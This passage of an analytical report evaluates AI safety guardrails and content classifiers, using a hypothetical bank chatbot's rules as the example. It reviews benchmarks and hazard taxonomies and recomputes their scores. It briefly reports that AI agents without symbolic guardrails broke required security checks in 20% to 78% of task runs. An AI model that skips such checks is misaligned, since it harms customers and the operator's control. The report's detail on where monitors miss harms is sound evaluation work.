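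Llama 3.1 8B's false alarm rate halved after the paraphrase, but Hu counts the direction of its errors as unchanged because it still made more false alarms than misses. Qwen2.5 7B's results barely changed, so a bank that tested only one of these models would misjudge how much wording matters for the other. Rerunning the same prompt with a different random seed made almost no difference to any of the models Hu checked, so chance doesn't explain the changes.

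These models are older and much smaller than GPT-5.6-sol, and Hu did not reword the policies of trained guard models. In Hu's separate comparison, which used each guard's own format, four guards raised fewer false alarms than the general models (4% to 19%, compared with an average of 33%). But two of the four missed more harmful content than the general models, which missed 18.2% on average. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

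### Does reasoning help with an unfamiliar policy?

Sreedhar and colleagues trained the same Llama model twice on the same safety data, once to give only a label and once to reason first. On standard safety tests, the reasoning version's average F1 was barely higher, at 0.841 compared with 0.832. The gap was wider on custom policies, at 0.878 compared with 0.845.

Nearly all of that gain came from CoSApien, whose policies can contradict ordinary safety rules. The score rose from 0.818 to 0.882 on CoSApien, but only from 0.871 to 0.876 on DynaGuardrail, which includes the bans on financial and tax advice. Sreedhar and colleagues attribute the small gain to the overlap between DynaGuardrail's rules and the training taxonomy. Reasoning seems to help most when the model has to set aside what it learned in training, and it may not have to do much of that to apply the bank's ban on investment advice.

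A version limited to one sentence of reasoning matched the full version on standard tests but fell to 0.854 on custom policies. Sreedhar and colleagues also trained a model that can run with or without reasoning. They suggest leaving reasoning off while the taxonomy stays the same and turning it on for new or altered policies. This gives the bank another setting to keep fixed, because staging and production can disagree under an identical policy if only one has reasoning turned on.

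Reasoning can also make results less repeatable. Sreedhar and colleagues ran each test four times with some randomness in the model's choice of words. On CoSApien, the F1 of the full reasoning model had a standard deviation of 0.020, compared with 0.008 for the one-sentence version. Two runs can have the same F1 but make mistakes on different messages, so the bank would have to compare the runs message by message to see whether the verdicts were consistent.

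### Pinning the policy and editing it

The bank can download gpt-oss-safeguard or Shieldstral, pin the weights, and keep the policy under version control with the rest of its code. It should leave the version number out of the text the model receives. When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details such as version tags and review notes to a policy, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts flipped, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe". Some of that is probably jitter, especially for GPT-5.4-mini, which had the highest figure. Still, a script that adds "staging" or today's date to the top of the policy would give the two environments different prompts for no benefit.

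If everything is held fixed, a policy-reading classifier that answers in one token should be about as repeatable as Llama Guard, which works in much the same way. The answers of one that reasons at length may vary more between runs. In both cases, the policy text changes only when someone edits it.

People will change a written policy often, because easy editing is the main reason to choose this design. OpenAI often launches a new model with a strict policy for Safety Reasoner and adjusts it as the company learns about the risks. Each adjustment deliberately changes the policy's meaning, but it may also change some verdicts by accident. If a rewrite with no intended effect flipped the verdicts on an extra 3% of the bank's 100,000 daily messages, that would be 3,000 messages, three times the number of harmful ones. The true figure is probably lower, since most of the messages are plainly harmless,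 but the bank can't assume it is zero.

How the bank divides its policy affects how much an edit can change. In a single long policy, as in Llama Guard's category list, any addition changes the prompt for every message. Long policies are also harder for models to follow. The DynaGuard researchers found that the accuracy of Qwen3, a general model, fell as the number of rules grew from one to more than 40. With Shieldstral, the bank can ask about investment advice and self-harm in separate runs, so editing one question doesn't change the other's score. This requires an extra run for each rule, but it isolates the rules from each other, just as separate checks in a registry would. Bai, He and colleagues describe a variant of SingGuard's fast mode that judges each rule separately but processes the shared message only once.

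Predictability also depends on how clearly the policy is written. *SingGuard* warns that ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting rules can cause inconsistent judgments. If a rule against "investment advice" doesn't mention savings accounts, the model has to decide whether they count, and a small change elsewhere in the policy could alter its decision.

Before it releases an edit, the bank can apply Weng and colleagues' formula to its own traffic. Suppose it runs the old policy twice on 2,000 saved messages and 20 verdicts differ, a jitter of 1%. If it then runs the new policy and 90 verdicts differ from the first run, the excess over jitter is 3.5%, or about 70 messages. A reviewer can read all 90 in an afternoon and see whether they concern the rule the edit was meant to change. The bank shouldn't rely on a published ranking of stable models, because GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of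 the four small judges to rewording under Weng and colleagues' first policy and the most sensitive under their second.

A provider can change just as many verdicts by retraining a fixed-category classifier. This happened to Perspective's customers, who had no old version to return to. If an edited policy causes problems, the bank can compare it with the old version line by line and restore that version within minutes.

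## What harms do fixed taxonomies miss?

When a message that the bank wants to stop gets past a fixed-category classifier, there are three possible explanations:

- *A missing category.* Nothing in the taxonomy describes the harm. An answer that recommends a competitor's mortgage breaks a house rule, but no list of hazards mentions competitors.
- *A different line.* The taxonomy has the category, but its guideline allows something the bank forbids. For example, a classifier might pass a supportive reply to a suicidal customer when the bank also requires a helpline number.
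- *A recognition failure.* The category and the guideline both cover the message, but the classifier passes it anyway. A customer who wants to forge an aunt's signature might ask for help with "a surprise for her".

The bank's ban on investment advice falls into different groups among these depending on the classifier. The original Llama Guard taxonomy has no category for it. Later versions have one called Specialized Advice, which includes financial advice, so the problem becomes deciding what that category covers. The bank and Meta may disagree about whether "Should I buy gold?" counts as a request for specialised advice.

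Each gap needs a different repair. A missing category calls for a new category or check, a different line calls for a new guideline or threshold, and a recognition failure calls for a better model. A single recall figure mixes all three. For a classifier with a fixed list,

recall = (share of harms with a category) × (share of those on the forbidden side of its line) × (share of those it recognises).

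Suppose again that 800 of the bank's 1,000 harmful messages a day break a house rule, and that the classifier has no category for these. The other 200 fall under its categories. Its guidelines forbid 90% of them, or 180, and it detects 90% of those, or 162. It therefore catches 16.2% of all the harmful messages. Detecting all 180 would raise this only to 18%. Adding a separate check that caught 90% of the house-rule violations would raise it from 16.2% to 88.2%.

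*SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails that read policies, describes Llama Guard, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and similar models as largely restricted to the risks on their predefined lists. Testers need rules from outside those lists to measure how much these models miss.

### A benchmark made from published rules

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the rules in *POLY-GUARD* from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity, and general regulation, including the EU AI Act and the GDPR (Europe's data protection law). In the general procedure, GPT-4o extracted the prohibitions from each document, split compound rules, merged duplicates and sorted the results. This produced more than 1,000 rules in over 400 risk categories.

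Language models with weak safety training then wrote items that break each rule. A second prompt turned each harmful item into a harmless one with as few changes as possible, so a request for a phishing email might become a request for a sample for staff training. The benchmark has more than 100,000 items, including statements, questions, instructions and conversations.

Kang and colleagues used separate procedures for some domains. For the EU AI Act, they scraped over 20,000 question-and-answer paths from an online compliance checker. About a fifth of the paths end in a prohibited system, and a model turned these into requests for help building one. For finance, they used five reports from bodies such as the OECD and FINRA, which oversees American brokers. A model wrote five harmful and five harmless requests for each rule, then reworded the harmful ones to hide their purpose.

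They ran 19 guardrails on the benchmark. These are some of the F1 scores, out of 100:

| Guardrail | Online communities | EU AI Act | Finance | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.9 | 5.3 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 83.5 |
| OpenAI moderation (multimodal) | 20.8 | 10.1 | 16.6 | 8.9 | 59.1 |
| Azure Content Safety | 16.6 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 56.9 | 28.3 | 64.1 | 46.0 | 80.2 |
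| WildGuard | 74.3 | 56.6 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 80.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3B, from IBM | 70.5 | 67.9 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 85.0 |

Azure's near-zero scores in finance and law are the clearest example of missing categories. A request for help with insider trading, for instance, fits none of its four categories. But Azure also scored only 33.2 on hate speech in Instagram-style posts, even though it has a category for hate. Those misses must come from where Azure draws the line for hate or from failing to recognize it, and the default severity setting may account for some of them.

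A guardrail can also catch a harm that has no category of its own. Most of the finance items are requests for help with fraud, money laundering or other financial crimes, so a broad idea of crime covers them. That probably explains why WildGuard, a general safety classifier, caught 77.1% of them.

Guardrail scores can vary as much within a domain as between domains. On the Instagram-style posts, the 19 guardrails averaged an F1 of 71.5 for hate speech and 27.3 for identity misrepresentation, such as posing as someone else. Nearly every safety taxonomy lists hate, but few have a category for impersonation.

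### Did the guardrails know the rules?

Kang and colleagues kept every guardrail's default configuration, and nothing in their description suggests that they put the rules in the prompts. Llama Guard 4 therefore judged the EU AI Act items by its own categories rather than the Act's rules. Its score of 5.3 fairly measures what a company would get by installing the model unchanged, but it doesn't show that the model would fail if given the Act's rules.

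Missing categories probably explain at least some of the low recall that Kang and colleagues found on social media items, where average precision was 70.1% and average recall was 47.9%. They attribute these results to a conservative bias, a preference for misses over false alarms. But a classifier with no category for a harm will pass it however cautious or aggressive its developers made it.

The F1 scores also need a baseline. Suppose a guardrail ignores the text and flags a random share q of a test set that is half harmful. Its recall is q and its precision is 50%, so

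F1 = 2 × q × 0.5 / (q + 0.5) = q / (q + 0.5).

The smallest Llama Guard 3 model, with one billion parameters, had a recall of 44.1% and an F1 of 46.7 on messaging and posting platforms. Flagging items at random with a probability of 44.1% would give an F1 of 46.9. In posts written in the style of X, the model flagged 44.3% of the harmful items and 45.2% of the harmless ones. These results suggest that it did no better than chance, perhaps because the researchers ran it incorrectly.

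Kang and colleagues nevertheless use this model to argue that smaller guardrails can outperform larger ones, because its average F1 was 48.5, compared with 42.3 for the eight-billion-parameter version. Random flagging can produce the same ranking. A guardrail that flagged every item would have an F1 of 66.7, higher than Llama Guard 4's score in every domain except cybersecurity.

Llama Guard 4's results in law are also weaker than they appear. Precision follows from recall r and F1:

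precision = F1 × r / (2r − F1).

A recall of 65.8% and an F1 of 56.6 imply a precision of about 50%. The model must therefore have flagged roughly two thirds of the harmless legal requests too, although averaging over categories may distort this calculation. A likely cause is its Specialized Advice category, which covers legal as well as financial advice. POLY-GUARD counts a flag on an ordinary request for advice as a false alarm, but the bank might count the same flag as correct.

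### Which harms did the benchmark leave out?

POLY-GUARD doesn't include the bank's ban on investment advice. Its prompt for extracting finance rules covered only malicious, illegal or unethical acts and excluded routine compliance, such as giving customers the right disclosures. The legal prompt had the same limits. High scores from WildGuard and Granite Guardian in finance therefore show that they can detect financial crime, but not that either would stop a chatbot from recommending gold.

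The human resources items are closer to house rules because they derive from technology companies' conduct codes. These codes cover subjects such as gifts, conflicts of interest and alcohol at work, some of which are legal. Llama Guard 4 had F1 scores of 36.3 and 39.9 on the two groups of companies. Missing categories are a plausible reason for the low scores. For example, Llama Guard 4 has no category for gifts from suppliers.

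Several features of the benchmark make the exact scores less reliable:

- Models wrote the items, and each label depends on whether the writing model followed its instructions. An item that was supposed to break a rule may not break it clearly.
- In finance and law, only the harmful requests went through the rewording that hid their purpose. The two halves therefore differ in style as well as in intent, and a guardrail could pick up on the style.
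- Most of the policies come from Western institutions and global platforms, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge.
- The false positive rates for OpenAI's older and newer moderation services are identical in all 23 Instagram categories, although their F1 scores differ in most of them. This looks like a copying error.

Two of the authors are also affiliated with Virtue AI, a company that sells guardrails and would benefit from evidence that existing ones have gaps. None of the 19 guardrails is Virtue AI's, so the comparison doesn't directly promote its product.

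These problems matter more for small differences between scores than for large ones. No plausible error in the labels would turn Azure's 0.0 in finance into a good score. Ordinary wording is also the easier case, since adversarial inputs lowered detection for all five guardrails tested on them.

### Does training on more taxonomies help?

A developer could try to close the gaps by training one model on many taxonomies. *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used 19 taxonomies with 167 policies in total, including POLY-GUARD's rules for human resources and education. Each training prompt contained a selection of policies from one taxonomy. Some examples also included an "others" category, to encourage reasoning beyond the listed policies.

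The model reasoned about the text, then gave a verdict and a category. Its reward in training was

R = F × (a × S + b × C), with a + b = 1.

S is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, and C is scored the same way for the category. F is 1 for a correctly formatted answer, 0.5 for one with unnecessary text after the reasoning, and 0 for a badly formatted one. A model that learned only to recognise harmful text in general would lose the reward for the category.

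Li and colleagues then tested GSPR on four datasets whose taxonomies it had not met in training:

| Model | Correct verdict | Correct category |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 91.77% | 5.96% |
| Qwen3-8B, a general model | 92.70% | 76.48% |
| GSPR, trained from Qwen3-8B | 93.11% | 79.85% |

Llama Guard's category score was very low, but its safe-or-unsafe verdicts were nearly as accurate as GSPR's. Li and colleagues read its answers and found that it could reply only in its own fixed format, so it could not name the new categories. This would matter little to a bank that only blocks or allows messages, but a bank that sends self-harm cases to a counsellor and fraud cases to investigators would need correct categories.

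The training raised Qwen3-8B's verdict score by only 0.41 percentage points. It raised the score of an older base model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 86.89% to 92.84%, about the level of Qwen3-8B without the training.

All four datasets cover general harms, such as hate and dangerous requests, under different headings. Like Mistral's test of Shieldstral, they therefore don't test a missing category. POLY-GUARD's finance and law items, which Li and colleagues didn't use, would have been a harder test.

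### What happens when only the policy changes?

A tester can isolate the effect of the rules by changing the policy while keeping the content the same. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* with 62 pairs of images. In each pair, an image-editing model had removed the unsafe part of one picture and left the rest alone, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. Human annotators then labelled every image under five policies.

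Under L1, the most permissive policy, every image in the set is safe. L3 and L4 resemble ordinary social norms. L5 is the strictest, and 59% of the images violate it. It is the closest to a house rule because it forbids things that most people consider harmless, such as a picture of a kiss.

The scores below are F1 out of 100, except under L1, where no image is unsafe and Piao and colleagues report accuracy:

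| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard (image version) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42.37 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model | 47.46 | 20.59 | 37.36 | 70.87 | 70.34 |
| The same model, fine-tuned on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same model, fine-tuned on L5 | 40.68 | 19.18 | 40.96 | 73.02 | 84.35 |
| Best model trained to follow policies | 54.24 | 23.08 | 35.90 | 72.58 | 66.17 |

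Llama Guard flagged very little under any policy, so it was fully correct only when the policy prohibited nothing. Fine-tuning on L1 trained the general model to label everything safe, and it kept doing so when the policy changed.

Piao and colleagues conclude that training on an extreme policy ruins performance on the others. The L1 result supports this, but L1 is unusual because every training label was "safe". Fine-tuning on L5 raised the score under L5 by 14 points and changed the scores under the other policies by less than seven points, with two rising slightly.

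Their remedy was to train a model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for giving the verdict that the policy requires. The best version scored 49.43 overall, against 48.68 for the untrained model and 22.73 for Llama Guard. (These scores differ from plain averages of the five columns, but the order is the same.) The trained model's lead of less than one point over the untrained model, on 62 pairs, is too small to establish an improvement, and it did worse under L5. As with GSPR, most of the ability to follow an unfamiliar policy seems to come from the underlying general model.

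### Can a few added policies carry over to others?

A guardrail may also miss a familiar harm because it appears in an unfamiliar format. If the bank's assistant can use tools, evidence of a harmful action may be in the middle of a long log of tool calls. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) presented each of 1,000 safety cases in up to five forms: a prompt, a response, a conversation, a log from one agent, and a log from several agents. They used these to retrain the smallest Qwen3Guard model (0.6 billion parameters) to give the same verdict on a case whatever its form.

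They tested it on three benchmarks. ATBench contains long logs of agents using tools, PolicyGuardBench pairs agents' actions with written rules, and DynaBench contains business rules that DynaGuard's developers wrote. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), which introduced PolicyGuardBench, distinguishes general safety from compliance with task-specific rules and finds that existing guardrails do not generalize from one to the other.

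The F1 scores, out of 100, were:

| Model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9.83 | 4.26 | 56.67 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.40 | 64.78 | 74.93 |
| UniGuard 0.6B with added policy data | 66.54 | 70.26 | 75.32 |
| PolicyGuard 4B, trained for PolicyGuardBench | 7.05 | 87.59 | 72.00 |

The main training data included no written policies, but the score on PolicyGuardBench still rose by 60 points, so much of the original failure must have come from the format. A longer list of categories would not have fixed this recognition failure.

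Pham and colleagues then added policies from PolicyGuardBench's own training data. The score on that benchmark rose by another 5.5 points, but the scores on the other two rose by less than half a point. PolicyGuard 4B is even more specialised. It has the best score on its own benchmark but almost no ability to judge ATBench's logs. If the bank trained a model on its investment rules, it should not expect the model to enforce its refund rules too. Pham and colleagues don't claim that UniGuard will work with entirely new policies or domains.

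### Can added checks close the gap?

For some rules, ordinary code can close this gap completely. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tested symbolic guardrails, which enforce a requirement through explicit rules instead of a model's judgment. The bank could, for example, block any card replacement until its software has confirmed the customer's identity. AI agents without such guardrails broke these requirements in 20% to 78% of task runs, depending on the model and the test. The guardrails made these violations impossible without reducing the number of tasks the agents completed.

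The result applies only to requirements that code can enforce. Software can confirm that an identity check took place, but no simple rule separates investment advice from an explanation of how bonds work, so a model still has to distinguish the two and can make mistakes.

Other rules depend on facts that aren't in the message. Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, describes guardrails for advice to refugees, with written policies in English and Farsi. Some criteria required knowing whether an organisation exists or a law is still in force. Guardrails that had only the text often approved answers they could not verify.

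Pakzad and a colleague gave a guardrail access to tools such as web search and had 35 conference participants compare it with a version without them. The two versions agreed on 90% of verdicts, but in one case the search uncovered a factual error that the version without tools had missed. The benefit depended on the model, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on every run and GPT-5 Nano rarely did. The bank would face a similar problem if an answer quoted last year's overdraft fee, because the guardrail could not catch the error without the current fee, however its categories or policy were worded.

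None of these studies measures the coverage of a check registry that a company has assembled for itself. POLY-GUARD tests Amazon's guardrails, which can block topics that a customer defines, but Kang and colleagues left them in their default configuration and tested every guardrail separately.

On posts written in the style of X, WildGuard caught 84.8% of the harmful items and flagged 38.6% of the harmless ones. Granite Guardian 3B caught 77.9% and flagged 42.2%. If a company ran both and blocked anything that either one flagged, it would catch between 84.8% and 100% of the harmful items and block between 42.2% and 80.8% of the harmless ones. The ranges are wide because these results don't show how much the two models' flags overlap.

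A registry's coverage also depends on who chooses the checks. In a fair test, several teams would each read the same policy documents and assemble their checks without seeing the test items. The tester could then run each team's registry and a single fixed-category classifier on the same items, and compare the harms they caught and the harmless messages they blocked.

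## How were the published hazard taxonomies chosen?

A classifier with a fixed list of harms misses whatever the list's makers left out. Some makers needed to moderate their own customers' traffic, while others wanted to demonstrate a method or build a test, and their purpose affected which harms they listed. They also borrowed from one another, so a harm that appears on every list isn't necessarily more important than one that appears on none.

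### OpenAI's five categories and Meta's six

OpenAI wanted a classifier for the text passing through its own service. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note that there is no widely agreed way to categorise undesired content. They chose five top-level categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The classifier also predicts three severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, hate that threatens or calls for violence, and extremely graphic violence.

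Many of the reasons Markov and colleagues give for their taxonomy concern labelling. They divided the categories by severity because calling for a group's members to be killed can have different consequences from calling them dishonest. The subcategories also reduced disagreement among labellers. Law played a small part. One subcategory covers sexual activities that could be illegal in real life, which mostly follows US law, according to a footnote. Markov and colleagues explain these divisions more fully than their choice of the five categories, which leave out fraud, drugs and weapons.

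Each category also needs training examples, which can be hard to find. Only about one in 2,500 (0.04%) of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled included self-harm, and about one in 6,000 (0.017%) included threatening hate. OpenAI had GPT-3 write artificial examples of self-harm to get started. A company might not do the same for a harm that is just as rare but less alarming.

Meta's list had a more limited purpose. Inan and colleagues chose risks that developers of language models commonly consider. They wanted a list that other researchers could use and that would help demonstrate their method of turning a language model into a classifier. They state that the list isn't meant to measure how well the model handles all potential risks.

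Meta's sample categories for Llama Guard are broad. Guns and Illegal Weapons also covers biological and chemical weapons, and Sexual Content doesn't distinguish between adults and children. Such categories are good enough for a demonstration, but a company that installed Llama Guard without changing the prompt was using them as its own safety policy.

### MLCommons and its 13 categories

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* by Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) gives the fullest published account of how a hazard taxonomy was chosen. It was the first paper from the AI safety working group that MLCommons, then known for measuring the speed of AI systems, formed at the end of 2023. The group's weekly meetings typically had more than 100 participants, and people from universities, civil society and companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA wrote the paper.

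A few of the authors did most of the work over 10 weeks, with comments from the meetings. They interviewed 12 civil society experts from outside the group and reviewed more than 25 taxonomies, 50 test datasets, 50 research and policy papers, and 10 sets of community guidelines from industry. They then refined the definitions by writing test prompts and deciding which category each one belonged in.

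The group designed the benchmark for a single use case, an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant in North America or Western Europe. It imagined three kinds of user: a typical adult, one with malicious intentions, and one at risk of self-harm. None of them uses technical tricks to get around a model's safety training. Vidgen and colleagues warn that good results don't automatically extend to more specific uses, such as financial advice and customer service. The imaginary bank's support assistant is therefore outside the benchmark's scope.

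A hazard had to meet at least one of three criteria to get a category:

- Countries widely recognise the activity as illegal. The group's reference for this was a set of model criminal codes written for countries recovering from conflict.
- The model's response poses a heightened risk to society, for example by spreading false information about an election.
- The response poses a heightened risk to individuals, for example by revealing private information about them.

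This produced 13 categories, of which seven had tests:

- *With tests:* violent crimes; non-violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; indiscriminate weapons, such as chemical and nuclear ones; suicide and self-harm; hate.
- *Without tests:* specialised advice; privacy; intellectual property; elections; defamation; sexual content.

The paper and MLCommons' *Benchmark for general purpose AI chat model* both attribute the missing tests to "feasibility constraints". The definitions suggest some of these constraints, since defamation, false election information and privacy violations all depend on facts that the conversation may not contain. This doesn't explain why there was no test for sexual content, which existing classifiers already detected, so the group may have run out of time.

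The bank's ban on investment advice is closest to the specialised advice category. Vidgen and colleagues define advice as an opinion that is both personalised and definitive. Under this definition, "You should move half your savings into gold" is advice and "Gold often holds its value when prices rise" is not, though the bank may want to block both.

### What did MLCommons leave out?

Vidgen and colleagues say that their taxonomy isn't comprehensive, and they list activities that fall outside each tested category. They also explain some of the limits of the tests themselves:

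| Left out | Stated grounds |
|---|---|
| Littering and speeding | They usually lead only to a municipal fine |
| Breach of contract | It usually leads only to civil penalties |
| Hate aimed at a profession or political group | Most countries don't prohibit discrimination on these grounds |
| Smoking and accidental injury | The person doesn't intend self-harm |
| Fad diets | They don't result in serious harm |
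| Profanity and general misinformation | The group planned to review them for the next version |
| Requests that are harmful only in context | The test prompts had to be clear-cut |

They also acknowledge that they didn't test the security of the models themselves. Hacking has no category or listed subcategory of its own, but it would probably count as a non-violent crime, because the paper places other lists' cybercrime categories there.

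An appendix compares the seven tested categories with 17 other taxonomies and finds substantial overlap. This overlap is weaker support for the list than it seems, because the matching is often loose. For example, the appendix counts Perspective's "toxicity" score as coverage of child sexual exploitation, non-violent crime and self-harm, although Inan and colleagues point out that Perspective has no self-harm category. The appendix also misses a match. It lists no coverage of child sexual exploitation for OpenAI, even though OpenAI's classifier had an output for sexual content involving minors.

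### Categories taken from laws and company policies

A taxonomy can also be built from existing government and company policies. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) presents the taxonomy behind the AIR-Bench safety benchmark. The researchers read every line of eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. They recorded each risk that a policy named, merged those that differed only in wording, and sorted the results into four levels. The lowest level has 314 categories, which are grouped into 45 broader ones, then 16, then four. The researchers did this without language models to avoid invented content, whereas POLY-GUARD's developers later used GPT-4o to extract most of their rules.

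OpenAI's usage policy prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. Google's policy for its Gemma models prohibited the unlicensed practice of any profession and misleading claims of expertise. The researchers treated legal, medical and financial advice as risks that both policies share. They added accounting and government services as separate categories because no other developer in the study mentioned them. The bank's rule on investment advice therefore has a counterpart in this taxonomy, but its rule on competitors probably doesn't, because that rule protects the bank's business rather than the public.

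The result still depends on which documents the researchers chose. They left out the policies of Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba as too general to add new categories. They also left out the frameworks that developers use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, because they wanted rules comparable to legal prohibitions.

A taxonomy made this way also includes what governments want to prohibit. Some Chinese companies' policies name risks such as "subverting state power", and *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* says efforts to make companies avoid some of these risks amount to censorship. A company that adopted all 314 categories would have to decide whether to enforce those too.

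Comparing 314 with MLCommons' 13 categories also overstates how much more the taxonomy covers, because the MLCommons categories have subcategories of their own. The non-violent crimes category, for instance, includes theft, human trafficking, property damage and financial crime. It is fairer to compare the 13 categories with the taxonomy's 16-group level.

*BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that supervise language models, takes three of its 11 hazard categories from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers left out the code's fourth systemic risk, loss of control, because they considered it inapplicable to this kind of test. They took the other eight categories from a review of existing taxonomies, including OpenAI's. They had found some earlier taxonomies too detailed,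 with more than 50 categories, and others not exhaustive enough.

### How NVIDIA and IBM chose theirs

NVIDIA also started from existing lists. For *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), it compared the categories of OpenAI, Perspective and Llama Guard and kept those that overlapped, both because it considered them the most relevant risks and because keeping them made classifiers easier to compare. It then separated violence from hate, and sexual content involving minors from other sexual content. NVIDIA thought its customers would value these distinctions, though broader categories might be easier to predict. The profanity and threat categories came from Perspective.

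The final taxonomy has 13 main categories, nine "sparse" ones, and a Needs Caution label for ambiguous text, which a company can choose to block or allow. The sparse categories include fraud and unauthorised advice, both of which matter to the bank. But all nine share the label "Other", which has only 132 examples in a dataset of about 26,000, compared with 2,979 for criminal planning. This label therefore gives a classifier few examples of either subject to train on, and doesn't distinguish between the nine categories.

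IBM's list covers more than harmful content. *Granite Guardian* (2024) lists seven risks that apply to prompts or answers in any chat: harm, social bias, profanity, sexual content, unethical behaviour, violence and jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safety training). Three more apply to systems that retrieve documents before answering: irrelevant retrieved text, answers that are unfaithful to that text, and answers that don't address the question. IBM included these three because they matter to businesses. For example, a faithfulness check might catch a misquoted overdraft fee, which a list of crimes and hate would miss.

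IBM also publishes a much wider catalogue of risks. According to *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), detectors such as Granite Guardian can help with some of these, including social bias and prompt injection. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), written from an auditor's perspective, argues that IBM's emphasis on automated detection gives too little weight to governance and human judgment, where many real failures begin. This criticism comes from a paper promoting a competing taxonomy, although IBM's tools now include that taxonomy too. The paper also notes that most specialist audit firms keep their risk lists private, so the published lists are only some of those in use.

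| List | Categories | Source of authority | Intended use | Are the reasons public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 | 5, plus 3 severe subcategories | OpenAI's judgment, with some US law | Moderating its own service | Mainly for the divisions |
| Llama Guard, 2023 | 6 | Risks that developers commonly consider | Demonstrating a classifier | Briefly |
| MLCommons v0.5 | 13, of which 7 have tests | Working group, experts and earlier lists | Testing general chat models | Yes, in detail |
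| AIR 2024 | 314 at the lowest level | 24 government and company policies | Safety tests and policy comparison | Yes, in detail |
| Aegis | 13 main, 9 sparse | Three earlier lists and customer needs | Training and testing classifiers | Yes |
| Granite Guardian | 10 | IBM's view of business needs | Detecting risks in business systems | Briefly |
| BELLS-O | 11 | EU code and earlier lists | Testing supervision systems | Briefly |

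### What do the usual criteria exclude?

Several of these lists rely on the law, because a company can defend a rule against theft more easily than a rule based on its own taste. But Vidgen and colleagues caution that laws differ between countries, contain surprising gaps and often need a lawyer to interpret. Their list includes prostitution under sex-related crimes, although it is legal in countries such as Germany. A list based only on what is illegal would also leave out most of the rules a company sets for itself.

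Severity is a sensible criterion when a team can write only a few tests, since help making a nerve agent could kill thousands of people. It is less useful for predicting what will go wrong in ordinary use. The bank's assistant may never receive a question about nerve agents, but it could misquote a fee to hundreds of customers in a week. Each mistake would be minor, so a list of severe hazards would leave them out.

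Taxonomy makers also prefer harms that a stranger can recognise from the text alone. Vidgen and colleagues excluded questions such as "What games do 15 year old boys like?", which a parent might ask before a birthday, but so might someone who wants to abuse a child. With such cases removed, all three annotators agreed on 85.4% of the answers they checked. NVIDIA's annotators, who had more categories to choose from, agreed about 74% of the time. Clear categories produce more consistent labels, but they favour harms that are easy to describe over ones that depend on who is asking.

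Keeping categories separate can exclude realistic cases too. The MLCommons group wanted every prompt to fit exactly one category, to avoid counting the same failure twice. Because terrorism belonged to the violent crimes category, the group left it out of the prompts about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, though it acknowledged that much of the danger from these weapons involves terrorism. It considered allowing several labels per prompt in later versions.

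NVIDIA treated overlap with its three source lists as a sign of relevance, but Perspective was built to score online comments, and OpenAI's categories resemble those of social media moderation. All three lists may include hate because it is one of the most important risks, or because moderators had been labelling it for years. A harm that arose only with chatbots, such as unauthorised advice, was less likely to appear on all three.

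### When the benchmark and the classifier share a list

A benchmark can expose a missing category only if it contains examples of the missing harm and a grader that can detect them. MLCommons v0.5 had neither. It tested 13 language models with prompts from seven hazard categories and used Llama Guard to decide whether each answer was unsafe. Llama Guard was "adapted to the specific MLCommons taxonomy", according to the MLCommons announcement in AIwire, *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024). The paper doesn't describe the adaptation, which may have been only a new category list in the prompt.

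Suppose a tester adds 1,000 questions about investments to this benchmark, and a model answers every one with a personal recommendation to buy gold. If the grader still has only the seven categories, it should mark all 1,000 answers as safe. The benchmark gives its best grade, "low risk", to any model with at most 0.1% unsafe answers in a test, so this model would get that grade for investment advice. Adding an investment advice category to the grader without adding the questions wouldn't help either, because the existing questions would rarely prompt such advice.

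The group checked its grader, Llama Guard, against human judgment. Three annotators reviewed 660 answers that Llama Guard had flagged and 660 that it had passed. They judged 358 of the flagged answers and 88 of the passed ones unsafe, which gives Llama Guard an accuracy of 70.4% on this sample. Their instructions defined an unsafe answer broadly, as one that creates or increases a risk of harm, so they could have noticed a harm outside the list. But the instructions also named the seven categories, and every answer they saw was a response to a prompt from one of those categories.

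The check was better at revealing recognition failures, and these seem more serious than the paper suggests. Vidgen and colleagues reweighted the accuracy to reflect all 560,170 answers, of which Llama Guard had flagged 27,045, and got 85.6%. (Their own figures give 85.1%.) The same scaling can estimate recall:

- Unsafe answers that Llama Guard flagged: 27,045 × 358/660, or about 14,700.
- Unsafe answers that it passed: 533,125 × 88/660, or about 71,100.
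- Recall: 14,700 / (14,700 + 71,100), or about 17%.

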